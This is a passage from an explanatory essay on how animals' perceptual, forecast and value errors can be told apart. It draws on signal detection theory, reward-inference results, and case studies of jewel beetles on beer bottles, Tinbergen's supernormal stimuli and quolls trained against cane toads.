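Prakash and colleagues go further than the theorem in believing that perception makes no inferences about an objective world, and that even shapes and three-dimensional space may belong only to our interface. The Fitness-only animal's success does not support this stronger claim, because the animal wins by using the probabilities of states of the world.

### Animals with more than one need

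Suppose the animal in the mineral example has a second need, for which more is always better, so that 10, 50 and 90 units are worth 1, 5 and 9. The payoff-tuned animal can no longer rank the patches usefully, because a red patch might hold 10 or 90 units and so is worth 5 on average, the same as a green one. No strategy gives it a better result, on average, than choosing at random.

| Sense | Average payoff when 50 is best | Average payoff when more is better |
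|---|---|---|
| Payoff-tuned: 10 and 90 look alike | 6.67 | 5.00 |
| Ordered: 50 and 90 look alike | 5.50 | 7.00 |
| Three colours: all look different | 6.67 | 7.67 |

If the two needs arise equally often, the ordered sense has an overall payoff of 6.25 and the payoff-tuned one has 5.83. The ordered sense is better when the second need accounts for more than about 37% of choices. The three-colour sense is best of all, unless the burden of the extra colour outweighs its benefit.

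Berke and colleagues make the same point with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. A sense tuned to egg-laying would make very fresh and very salty pools look alike. But the frog also eats fly larvae, and it would be unable to find the most nutritious ones, which live in fresh water. In 2012, Hoffman and Manish Singh had written that they saw no principled reason why having more needs should make perception more accurate, and that the question would stay open until someone modelled it. Berke and colleagues ran such simulations and found that the difference between payoff-tuned and accurate senses disappeared as the number of independent needs grew.

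A defender of the interface theory could suggest that the frog's sense is tuned to its needs on average. Berke and colleagues answer that an average doesn't help when the frog has to act, because it needs to know how good this pool is for eggs or for food right now.

Their reply assumes that perception stays the same when goals change. If hunger altered how salty a pool seemed, the frog could use one interface for feeding and another for laying eggs. There is some reason to think perception is not that flexible. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and a stick looks much the same whether one wants to burn it or use it as a weapon. Taste may be similar, since sugar still tastes sweet to someone who has lost the desire for sweet things because of nausea.

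The reply also works only if different needs are best met by different amounts. If 50 units were best for every purpose, a sense tuned to payoff would serve them all. So the reply gives us reason to trust perception of features with many uses, such as distance and shape, but much less reason to trust a sense with a single use. The male jewel beetle's way of recognising a mate may be such a sense.

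Prakash and colleagues answer the objection that payoffs change by arguing that both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment, so Fitness-only still does at least as well as Truth. This is correct, but it assumes that the animal can work out new averages whenever its needs change, which it can do only if it still has information about the states of the world. In the mineral example, no calculation can help an animal choose between 10 and 90 once they look the same. Their answer therefore defends a way of making decisions, but it doesn't weaken the case for a sense that distinguishes 10 from 90.

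Martínez reaches a conclusion like that of Berke and colleagues by a different argument. In his model, based on bark beetles, the best response to a cue depends on the context, which the part of the animal that detects the cue cannot access. That part therefore cannot work out the cue's value, so the most useful thing it can pass on is an accurate report. Another part then combines the report with information from elsewhere. Martínez concludes that Hoffman's argument works only for animals that act on a single cue. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, add changes in the environment to Hoffman's model and also find that selection favours partly accurate perception. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) argues from the demands of the task that vision needs an accurate internal model of the surroundings.

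### Distorted views of what pays

The argument from many needs gives reason to expect an animal to perceive accurately what is there, but not to judge accurately how good it is. In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) simulated agents whose view of the payoffs could evolve. The agents played the Prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets more than 1 and the cooperator loses something. A player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

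Each of the 500 agents played against three neighbours. It inherited a belief about the payoffs from its parent, with occasional small mutations, and learned from experience how often its neighbours cooperated. It then made the choice that looked better given that belief. The real payoffs determined which agents had offspring, and the offspring replaced neighbours that had died.

In a friendly world, where a lone defector got 1.3 and a lone cooperator lost 0.3, most agents evolved a false view of the game in which cooperating seemed the only sensible choice, and none saw the game as it was. In a more competitive world, where the figures were 1.9 and 0.9, most agents evolved a roughly correct view, and cooperation was much rarer. An agent in the friendly world that saw the truth could have gained in the short term by exploiting its neighbours. But because offspring settle close to their parents,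 agents with the same false view tend to live side by side and benefit from one another's cooperation.

Kaznatcheev and colleagues take this as support for the interface theory. However, their agents see correctly whether a neighbour has cooperated, and are wrong only about the game's payoffs. Kaznatcheev and colleagues allow that a false payoff could stand for a mistaken belief or for a feeling, such as a dislike of inequality. An agent that wrongly expects to gain little by cheating acts just like one that knows the gain but would feel bad about it, and the simulation does not distinguish between them. The first agent makes a forecast error, while the second has the facts right. Whether the second agent's feeling is a value error depends on the standard, since the feeling makes the agent forgo an immediate gain but helps its neighbours.

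Nothing in an agent's life can correct its view of the payoffs, because it learns only from what its neighbours do. If it could compare the payoffs it expected with those it received, a false view might not last.

### False beliefs from sound learning

Even an animal that learns from payoffs can keep a false belief if the belief stops it from gathering evidence. Meacham and Bergstrom (2018), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, show this with a model of a fox that finds burrows. A burrow may hold a rabbit, worth 1, or a badger, worth −1. In a good environment a quarter of burrows hold badgers, and in a bad one three quarters do. The fox starts out thinking both environments are equally likely and learns more only by digging.

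With these figures, each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. After one badger the odds are 3 to 1, and digging again will probably leave the fox worse off. It should still dig, because if the environment is good it can go on catching rabbits for the rest of its life. Once it has met two more badgers than rabbits, the odds are 9 to 1 and it should give up. After that it learns nothing more, so its belief never changes.

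Meacham and Bergstrom calculated what a population of foxes would believe after 20 chances to dig if every fox followed the best strategy. In the bad environment, only 0.2% wrongly thought that the environment was probably good. In the good environment, 11.1% wrongly thought that it was probably bad, which is close to the one-in-nine chance that a fox there will ever be two badgers ahead. Wrongly fearful foxes are more common because they stop digging and so don't discover their mistake, while a fox that is too hopeful keeps digging and soon finds out.

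A less cautious strategy would help some of these foxes, but it would do worse on average, so natural selection would not favour it. In this version, a badger harms a fox exactly as much as a rabbit benefits it, so the pessimism does not arise because false alarms are less harmful than missed dangers. The pattern held for over 93% of the combinations of badger frequencies that Meacham and Bergstrom tried.

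In a second version, the fox can listen at the burrow before deciding whether to dig. Badgers are equally common in both environments, but in the good one they are much louder than rabbits and so easier to avoid. The penalty for meeting a badger is now 19. Noises give the fox some information even when it doesn't dig, so it can't get stuck for ever, but mistaken fear is still more common than mistaken confidence. In the good environment 8.8% of foxes were wrong, compared with 4.5% in the bad one.

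A fearful fox makes a forecast error, because it recognises burrows correctly but is wrong about what digging will bring. Someone who gives up chicken after one bout of illness may be in the same position, because they never eat the meal that would show them chicken is safe. Under the model, such people would need new experience, and Meacham and Bergstrom point out that exposure therapy provides it by having anxious patients face what they avoid. They do not test the model on patients, and it leaves out cases in which being afraid of failure causes it, as in exam nerves.

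### Whether values get the same check

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that beliefs and desires evolved under different pressures. Spurrett (2015) sets out the argument in *The Natural History of Desire* before criticising it. Sterelny begins with animals that respond to a single cue. A cockroach runs when it feels a gust of air, which works well because such gusts often come from predators. But other animals can exploit a simple response. Some predators copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that come. Cuckoos lay eggs that look like those of reed warblers, so a warbler has to consider an egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. Sterelny thinks that beliefs grew out of this ability to combine many cues, once animals could also use the result to choose among several responses.

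Sterelny argues that no part of an animal's body gains by sending it a false signal of hunger or thirst, because all the parts share in the same reproductive success. Over time, evolution should make these signals clearer, and a few drives with a fixed order of priority can then decide much of what an animal does. He asks what an animal would gain from having preferences about drinks when it could just feel thirsty. He accepts that humans and perhaps a few other species act on preferences about the outside world, but thinks that even in humans these control only some behaviour.

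Spurrett replies that signals can be unclear without any deceit. The ratio of cold to warm receptors is about eight to one in the human nose and four to one in the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain has to combine these uneven signals to work out whether the body needs warmth. Spurrett's other example, artificial sweeteners that set off sugar receptors, is weaker because Sterelny could answer that sweetness is a signal from food and so belongs to the outside world. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) also questions whether the body is free of conflict. Genes within one animal can have different interests, and other organisms living inside it may interfere with its signals.

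Spurrett's best objection holds even if the body's signals are perfect. A thirsty animal can go to a waterhole or eat something juicy, and these options differ in the time and energy they take and the danger they carry. Even if the animal knows exactly how thirsty it is, it can't tell from that alone whether the water is worth the risk of meeting a lion. An animal that follows a fixed order of priorities will sometimes choose wrongly. It would do better with preferences, by which Spurrett means estimates of how much each action is worth on a common scale.

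Such preferences may even be older than beliefs. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett points out that some reinforcement-learning programs learn to choose well without any model of their surroundings. He treats this evidence with caution, because programmers often solve the problem of perception in advance. A chess program, for example, receives the position of every piece and does not have to recognise a bishop by sight.

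If Spurrett is right, animals need to track value as carefully as they track the outside world. He treats preferences as estimates of future reward, though, so experience corrects the estimates but not what counts as rewarding. Sterelny's argument does not explain what would correct that. An animal can learn from an honest hunger signal that it is short of energy, but not how much energy should matter compared with sleep or safety.

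The argument from many needs doesn't help much either. An animal uses its sense of distance to feed, flee and climb, so a distortion that helps with one is likely to cause trouble with another. A liking for sweetness has a narrower use, which is to set how much weight the animal gives to one kind of outcome. It competes with other likings, and an animal that cares too much about sweetness will neglect other things it needs. Natural selection can correct that, but only over generations and only by the standard of fitness. If the cola drinker misjudges how far away his glass is, his hand misses it and he corrects himself at once, but nothing corrects the weight he gives to sweetness that quickly.

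## How to tell a wrong perception from a wrong value

Suppose a deer runs from every rustle in the grass, though most rustles are only the wind. It may think predators are more common than they are, or it may know how common they are and put too much weight on avoiding an attack. It runs in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the running alone which error it is making.

### One choice with two explanations

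An animal that weighs its options should flee when

probability of attack × loss if attacked > cost of fleeing

Suppose the real probability of an attack is 0.2, an attack would cost the deer 4 units of fitness, and fleeing costs 1. The expected loss from staying is 0.8, so the deer should stay. A pessimistic deer has the loss right but makes a factual error by putting the probability at 0.5. A fearful deer has the probability right but makes a value error by treating the loss as 10. Both expect to lose 2 by staying, so both flee. Both would stay if fleeing cost more than 2, so changing the cost of fleeing does not tell them apart.

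Human choices can be just as ambiguous. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 1% risk of losing 1,000, which most people would pay a premium of 15 to insure against, even though the expected loss is only 10. A buyer may be treating the risk as if it were at least 1.5%, or the loss as if it were at least 1,500. Other distortions never show up in a choice. The paper proves that in a one-step decision, exaggerating or shrinking the rewards doesn't change the best action as long as their ranking stays the same.

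New evidence can distinguish the two deer. Suppose a twig snaps, a sound four times as likely when an attack is coming as when it isn't. The fearful deer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and its expected loss from 2 to 5. The pessimistic deer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but its expected loss rises only to 3.2. If fleeing now means a loss of 4, the fearful deer runs and the pessimistic one stays.

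This works only if a deer loses the same amount by fleeing whether or not an attack is coming, and it may not. A deer that leaves good grass gives up a meal if there is no predator, but if there is one, it would have lost the meal anyway. Suppose the loss the pessimistic deer assigns to fleeing is 0.4 times the fearful deer's when an attack is coming and 1.6 times the fearful deer's when none is. The two deer will then act alike whatever they hear. After the twig snaps, for example, both will run as long as the fearful deer assigns fleeing a loss of less than 5.

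Decision theorists call an agent's utility *state-dependent* when the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. If we halve an agent's probability for one state and double the value of everything that can happen in it, that state contributes as much to the agent's decisions as before. We can raise the probabilities of the other states and lower their values in proportion, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Leonard Savage's classic theory of choice recovers a single set of probabilities from an agent's preferences by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state, but we cannot confirm that assumption from the agent's choices alone.

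### Why watching for longer does not help

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. It proves the more general result that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The cola drinker may love cola and be good at getting what he wants, or he may hate it and always choose what he likes least. He may also want nothing, and have a planner that produces cola drinking whatever the reward. This holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

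Preferring the simplest explanation would not lead us to the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the man who hates cola and always chooses badly is about as simple to describe as the man who loves it and chooses well, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes very little extra code. The man who wants nothing is simpler still, since describing him takes little more than describing what he does. A realistic account would be longer because it has to specify how strong each of the man's biases is.

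Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this last point, based on the failure of past attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. The result also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language to make any given explanation short.

To get further, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what an agent is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Biologists make one when they assume that a male beetle is looking for a female. We could try to do the same for humans by assuming that our goals match what evolution selects for, but Armstrong and Mindermann reject this because the two clearly differ.

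The theorem also applies to experiments, because an animal's response to an experiment is itself behaviour. Experiments are still useful because the assumptions they need are often easy to accept, for example that a hungry rat wants food.

### Sensitivity and threshold

*Signal detection theory* separates how well an agent can tell two things apart from how readily it acts. Suppose each rustle gives the deer an impression of danger that we can measure on a scale. The impressions from harmless rustles average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Those from predators have the same spread but a higher average, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The larger d′ is, the less the two sets of impressions overlap, so d′ measures the deer's *sensitivity*. The deer flees whenever the impression exceeds a threshold.

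An observer can work out both quantities from the hit rate H, which is the proportion of predators the deer flees from, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the proportion of harmless rustles it flees from:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.977) is about 2. The number c gives the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means the deer is quick to flee.

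| | Flees from predators | Flees from harmless rustles | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpy deer with good hearing | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| Deer that cannot hear the difference | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Both deer run from half of all harmless rustles, so counting how often they run needlessly would not tell them apart. We also need to know how often each deer runs from real predators.

The theory is less helpful in explaining *why* a threshold is low. Let p be the probability of a predator before the deer hears anything, L the loss if it stays and a predator attacks, and C the cost of fleeing. If fleeing always works, the deer should run when what it hears is more likely to come from a predator than from the wind by a factor of at least

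[(1 − p)/p] × [C/(L − C)]

With C at 1, a deer that puts p at 0.2 and L at 10 should run when this factor is above 0.44, and so should a deer that puts p at 0.5 and L at 3.25. A low threshold could therefore come from an exaggerated belief or an exaggerated fear, even when signal detection shows that the animal's senses are good.

*Error management theory*, developed by the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss, explains why natural selection might favour a low threshold. When one kind of mistake does more harm than another, a bias towards the less harmful one can be an advantage. If missing a predator does ten times as much harm as running from the wind, a deer should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 10%. At 11%, the deer should still run, even though 89 flights in 100 will be needless.

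The theory's critics point out that a biased choice does not require a biased belief. The deer that runs at 11% may know that the chance is exactly 11%, so its many needless flights are no evidence that it overestimates the danger. Overestimating may make it do worse. If the real chance is 4%, the deer should stay, but a deer that triples this to 12% will run.

An exaggerated belief can still be useful if it makes up for another fault. A deer that treats the loss as 5 when it is really 10 will flee at the right times if it also doubles its estimates of the danger. Error management theory therefore gives us reason to expect biased choices, but we can't tell from it whether the bias lies in what the animal believes or in what it cares about.

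### Four tests

The following tests narrow down the source of a harmful choice. Their order matters because an animal that can't tell a bottle from a mate will keep choosing the bottle no matter what it values.

| Test | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination: can the agent tell the two things apart when it earns a reward for doing so? | Its senses can detect the difference. | A perceptual error is likely. |
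| Information: does correct information change the choice? | The agent probably had a fact wrong. | A value error becomes more likely. |
| Devaluation: does the choice change when the outcome becomes worthless? | The agent was choosing for the sake of that outcome. | The choice is a habit, or the agent wanted something else. |
| Report: does the agent say that it knew the facts and wanted the thing anyway? | A value error is likely. | The answer may point to a mistaken belief. |

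An animal can pass the discrimination test because the test has taught it a difference it had never noticed. It can also fail because it doesn't care about the reward. Even a fair pass shows only that the animal can tell two things apart, not that it knows what they are. A shopkeeper may see that two banknotes differ slightly and still think the forged one is real.

The information test assumes that the information reaches whatever part of the mind makes the choice. *Preference vs Aversion*, from the lecture notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, points out that someone who falls ill after a meal may develop an aversion to the food even if they conclude that something else made them ill. Learning the facts would not change their choice, even though their aversion rests on a factual mistake. The test can also mislead in the other direction. We can't explain anything to an animal,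 so we have to give it an experience instead, and an unpleasant experience may change what the animal likes as well as what it expects.

In a devaluation test, experimenters train a rat to work for a food, then make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. They then see whether the rat still works for it. A rat that does may be acting from habit. But the lecture notes cite experiments by Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson in which rats kept seeking a sugar solution after becoming averse to it. The rats apparently had to taste it again before the aversion could affect what they sought.

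Dickinson had a similar experience. He ate watermelon for the first time, then drank too much red wine and felt ill. The next day he was thirsty and walked back to the melon stall, but the sight of the fruit put him off, and when he took a bite he disliked it. He had known what he was looking for and expected to enjoy it, though an observer might have called his walk a habit. He was wrong only about how the melon would taste to him, which is a forecast error.

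An animal that stops choosing a food may have lost its appetite, so the test needs a second food for comparison. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) used chicken in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*. They put out 2,395 baits in four gorge systems in north-western Australia, using carcasses of poisonous cane toads with the poison removed and a nausea-causing chemical added. Wild freshwater crocodiles soon learned to avoid the toad baits but went on eating chicken, so they were still hungry and could tell the two baits apart.

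Only people can give a report, and they may not know why they chose as they did. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people described their values differently depending on the order of the questions, and overlooked their own biases. A report is more reliable about what someone believes than about what motivated them, and more reliable before a choice than after it, when they may want to justify themselves.

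### Jewel beetles and beer bottles

*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) was the first scientific report of male jewel beetles mating with bottles. The two entomologists had noticed the beetles on "stubbies", short brown beer bottles, and set out four more as an experiment. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers moved them. WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) adds that one male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals. The beetles were not after beer, since the bottles were dry and the males did not gather at the opening.

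Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males were attracted by the colour of the glass and the light reflected from small bumps near the base. A female's wing cases are brown and covered in small dents that reflect light in a similar way. Wine bottles of a different brown drew no males, according to Scientific American. Rangers in Western Australia have since found the beetles on fluorescent work clothes, so a match in colour or reflected light may be enough to attract them.

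This evidence supports a perceptual error, but it doesn't test whether a male can tell a bottle from a female, because the bottles were put out on their own. If a male were offered both and went to each equally often, he would seem unable to tell them apart, at least while looking for a mate. If he always chose the female, he could tell them apart and would be mounting bottles because his threshold for mounting is low. If he preferred the bottle, it would attract him more strongly than a real mate does.

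A male's threshold can be expected to be low. Gwynne and Rentz explain in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* that sperm takes little effort to produce, so a male loses little by an occasional mistake, whereas reproduction demands much more of a female. They say they have never heard of a female making such an error. However, they found pieces of many dead beetles around the more attractive bottles, where ants had dragged the males off. The mistake can now be fatal, but it probably did little harm before there were bottles, when a male who mounted the wrong thing would soon have moved on.

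We could also describe the beetle as having a wrong value: he sees a brown, shiny, bumpy object accurately, and he wants objects with those features. If his brain contains only a link from those features to mounting, this description and the perceptual one predict the same behaviour in every experiment. The perceptual description is still more useful, because it explains why he responds to these features and not others: they used to identify females.

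Whether we call the beetle's mistake a wrong perception or a wrong value would matter more if he also used his identification of females for other purposes. For instance, if males also chased rivals away from females, and one chased rivals away from a bottle, that would suggest he had classified the bottle as a female and that this classification was guiding all his behaviour towards it.

### Birds that prefer giant eggs

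The biologist Niko Tinbergen gave nesting birds dummy eggs made of plaster. Most preferred dummies that were larger than their own eggs, with stronger colours and bolder markings. Some small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey speckles chose to sit on a bright blue dummy with black spots, which was so big that they kept sliding off. Tinbergen called such an object a *supernormal stimulus*, meaning it provokes a stronger response than the natural thing the response evolved for.

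He found the same effect in herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to be fed. The chicks pecked more at a red knitting needle with three white bands than at an accurate model of a gull's head, so they seem to respond to a few features, such as redness and contrast, rather than to the whole bird.

The songbirds must have been able to tell the giant dummy from their own eggs, since they preferred it, but they may still have mistaken it for an egg. Signal detection theory shows how a bird could be more certain that the dummy was an egg than that its own egg was. Suppose that, on some scale of size, the pebbles and other objects around a nest average 0 and eggs average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An object of size 2 is then about 7 times as likely to be an egg as not, and an object of size 4 about 400 times. A bird that relied on this pattern would be most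 certain that the giant dummy was an egg. The rule works well as long as nothing larger than an egg is placed in the nest.

The preference could also come from what the bird values. Larger eggs may produce stronger chicks, so a bird that recognised everything in its nest as an egg might do well to favour the largest. Such a bird would sit on a giant plaster egg because it gave size too much weight.

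These explanations make different predictions if the bird has other strong evidence that both objects are eggs. An experimenter could make both warm and play the sounds of an unhatched chick from inside each. If the bird had preferred the giant because it was surer that the giant was an egg, the preference should weaken, because size would now add very little evidence. If the bird simply valued size, it should go on preferring the giant. Tinbergen's finding that birds like large dummies fits both explanations, so we don't yet know which is right about the eggs.

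The bird's persistence after sliding off the egg tells us little about whether it is mistaken about the egg or values it too much, even though sliding off might seem to be the kind of correct information that should change its choice. A bird sitting on real eggs gets little sign for days or weeks that it is succeeding, so natural selection had little opportunity to produce a bird that gives up when sitting goes badly.

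A supernormal stimulus may do little harm, as when a gull chick pecks at a knitting needle. But the harm can be great when another species exploits the response. A cuckoo chick's begging calls, for example, sound like a whole brood of reed warblers, and the warblers work hard to feed a chick that is not theirs.

Ecologists use a different term, *evolutionary trap*, for cases where animals make a harmful choice, despite having a better option, because the environment has changed and a cue they follow is no longer reliable. Beer bottles are a trap for jewel beetles whether or not the beetles prefer them to females.

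### Quolls and cane toads

The northern quoll is a cat-sized Australian marsupial that eats insects, lizards, frogs and other small animals. Cane toads, introduced to Queensland in 1935, carry a poison very different from those of native frogs, and a quoll that attacks a large toad usually dies. Several quoll populations died out soon after the toads arrived. Jolly et al. (2018), in *Out of the frying pan*, write that quolls prey on the toads "mistakenly", a word that doesn't specify what the mistake is.

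A quoll that eats a toad seems most likely to be making a forecast error. It can see and smell the toad, and it is right that most animals of that shape are good to eat, but it is wrong about what eating this one will do. It may also be making a perceptual error if it mistakes the toad for a native frog. There is no sign of a value error, because the things it wants, to eat frogs and to stay alive, are not bad for it.

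Many predators correct this forecast by experience. The biologist Rick Shine explains in The Nature Conservancy's *Can Helicopter-deployed Toad Sausages Save Australia's Northern Quoll?* (2015) that the amount of poison in a toad rises steeply with its size. Small predators attack small toads, fall ill, recover and then leave toads alone. A quoll is big enough to attack a large toad, so its first attack usually kills it.

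O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, gave quolls a safe version of that experience. They fed each of 31 young captive quolls a dead toad weighing less than 2 grams, too small to kill, with a drug that causes nausea. Another 31 quolls received no training. They then offered some of the quolls from both groups a small live toad. Four of the ten untrained males attacked it, compared with one of the eleven trained males, who bit the toad and immediately let it go. No females in either group attacked. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained quolls met their toad behind mesh and could not taste it.

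O'Donnell and colleagues then fitted all the quolls with radio collars and released them where toads were common. Toads killed at least five of the 17 untrained males, some within hours, and two trained males. No female in either group is known to have died this way. The trained quolls came across at least as many toads as the untrained ones (an average of 5.3 against 3.5 along the routes the researchers followed), so meeting fewer toads does not explain their better survival.

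| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Males: estimated survival per day | 88% | 58% |
| Females: estimated survival per day | 94% | 84% |

If these daily rates held for ten days, 28% of trained males and fewer than 1% of untrained males would remain. The real figures must be higher, because the estimates count some quolls as dead that had only left the area, and because the first days after release are the most dangerous. The drug also kills parasitic worms, so it might have helped the trained quolls in other ways.

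The difference between the sexes suggests that perception matters too. Males often attack a large unfamiliar frog without sniffing it, whereas females are more cautious. A male could therefore have as good a sense of smell as a female but not use it. In signal detection terms, he may have a lower threshold for attacking or collect less evidence before he decides.

It is also unclear what the training changed. A quoll that has felt sick after eating toad may expect to feel sick again, which would correct its forecast. Or it may now find the taste or smell of toad disgusting, which would change its liking without teaching it anything about poison. Either change would keep the quoll alive, so successful training doesn't prove that the original error was a forecast error.

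The two trained males that died are also hard to diagnose. O'Donnell and colleagues suggest that the drug may not have made them sick, so they learned nothing. Alternatively, they may have learned to avoid tiny dead toads but not recognised a large, moving one as the same kind of animal. In that case, their forecast about toads would have been right, and they would have died because of a perceptual error.

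Feeding toads to captive quolls by hand cannot protect a wild population, so Indigo, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Not such silly sausages*, made toad sausages. Each contained minced toad legs, one tiny whole toad and the same drug. They fed these to nine captive quolls from an island without toads, and beef sausages to nine others. The next evening, they showed each quoll a dead adult toad in a wire cage.

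| Average time spent | Toad sausage | Beef sausage |
|---|---|---|
| All contact with the toad | 37 seconds | 92 seconds |
| Sniffing | 31 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Pawing, licking or biting at the cage | 0.1 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

The groups were small, and two of the nine quolls offered a toad sausage did not eat it. The beef sausages lacked both the drug and the taste of toad, so the quolls that ate toad sausage may have lost interest partly because toad was no longer new to them. Feeding some quolls toad sausage without the drug would have tested this.

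In the wild, 28 of the 46 quolls that came across a toad sausage took it the first time. Indigo and colleagues estimate that 40% to 68% of those 28 then avoided the sausages. This only tests whether quolls avoid sausages, and a quoll that refused the next one could still attack a toad.

Releases of trained quolls in Kakadu National Park had poor results, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture. Of 22 trained quolls released in 2016, three were still alive at the site three weeks later. Toads seem to have killed four and dingoes six. Of nine released in 2017, two survived, and toads probably killed five. Survival is a poor measure of whether an animal has corrected a particular mistake, because a quoll that has learned to avoid toads can still be killed by a dingo.

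The largest trial had worse results. *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level* (Indigo 2023) reports on three wild quoll populations that received toad sausages before the toads arrived and four that did not. After the toads arrived, the populations given sausages fell by 94%, and the others fell by 65%. The sausages may not have caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign the populations to the two groups at random. But the trial does not support the idea that the sausages protect quolls.

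Indigo suggests that the dose of the drug may have been too low, and found that most quolls had lost their aversion within 120 days of training. Earlier studies may have seemed to show a longer effect because some quolls avoid toads from birth. If so, a quoll that refuses a toad months after training may have avoided toads all along. To find out, researchers would have to test each quoll's response to toads before training as well as after.

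## Why a substitute goal can work better than the real one, and when it fails

Natural selection favours whatever raises fitness, but animals want food, warmth and sex instead of fitness itself. An animal that wanted only to leave descendants would first have to find out which foods, places and mates lead to them, and one life is too short for that. If it could find out, it would value sugar only as far as sugar helped it leave descendants, and cheap cola would not tempt it.

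### Why animals do not pursue fitness

Trial-and-error learning depends on results that come soon and often. If offspring were a young chimpanzee's only reward for trying an unfamiliar fruit, she would wait years for a result, and would then have to separate the fruit's effect from those of thousands of other meals, journeys and fights. She would also have few results to learn from, because she will have only a few offspring in her life. Death greatly affects fitness, but it comes too late for the animal to learn from it. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* quotes the computer scientist David Ackley, who looked for the least informative teacher he could find and decided that it was death. By contrast, she tastes the sweetness of a fruit almost at once and with every bite.

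Natural selection can use results that are useless to a single animal, because it adds them up over many lives. A liking for sugar can spread this way even though no chimpanzee ever learns why it helps. *Learning and evolution* similarly argues that what an individual senses during its life reflects its fitness only very indirectly, but that evolution may turn some of this information into reinforcement signals that the individual produces for itself.

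An experiment with artificial neural networks shows that selection can build in a response to a cue even if the individual never receives a measure of its own success. Ben-Iwhiwhu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems*, bred networks to find a goal in a branching maze. They selected networks to reproduce by their total reward, but the networks themselves received only small images of their surroundings. The goal moved at unpredictable times, so no network could succeed by inheriting a single route. The networks still evolved the ability to recognise images that went with reward.

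As the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides put it, organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An *adaptation* is an inherited mechanism that spread because it raised the fitness of those who had it, such as a liking for sugar. The mechanism responds to its trigger whether or not responding still raises fitness. If men maximised fitness, they would compete fiercely to donate sperm, since a donor can have many children with very little effort. Most men have no interest in donating, because sperm banks do not trigger the desires that used to lead to children.

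### Inheriting a way to judge

An animal can inherit what to do, as a gull chick inherits its pecking at red spots. It can also inherit what to count as good, and learn how to get it. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes a simulated world in which agents inherited both. One part of each agent chose its actions, and another judged how good its present situation was. If an agent judged its situation to be better after an action, it became more likely to repeat that action in similar situations. Learning changed how an agent acted, but its way of judging could change only from one generation to the next.

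Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. This makes sense because an agent that can't learn has to be right from the start about what to do, while one that learns from a standard that selection has never improved may become very good at getting things that are no use to it. Ackley and Littman also ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

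This design leaves room for inherited judgements that are wrong. Suppose an agent inherits a strong tendency to run from predators along with a judgement that being near a predator is good. Because it runs, it rarely gets near a predator and has little chance to learn to approach one, so the bad judgement does little harm and selection against it is weak. The mistake would begin to matter if the tendency to run grew weaker, or if the agent lived long enough for learning to override it. An agent with a sound judgement can also learn to overcome a bad inherited habit. An animal's success therefore doesn't show that everything it values is good for it.

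It is also hard to improve on evolved agents by hand. Kelly reports that Ackley noticed his evolved creatures were not using some resources, and edited their genes so that they did. The edited creatures did better individually than any before them, but their population was always smaller, and Ackley doubted that it would last more than 300 generations. Kelly takes this as proof that what is best for an individual may not be best for its species. One set of edits in one simulated world is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it shows that an individual's performance can be a poor proxy for how well its population does.

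### Searching for the best reward

Ackley and Littman let values evolve. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, instead searched directly for the reward function that would make a learning agent fittest. They kept fitness, which the experimenter counts, separate from reward, which the agent learns from. If F(h) is the fitness an agent achieves over a life history h, the best reward function is

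r* = the reward function r for which the average of F(h) is highest

where the average covers many lives in many environments. One candidate in the search was always a *fitness-based* reward, which depends only on the events that count towards fitness. The winner therefore can't do worse than that candidate, by definition. What the experiments can show is how much better it does and what it rewards.

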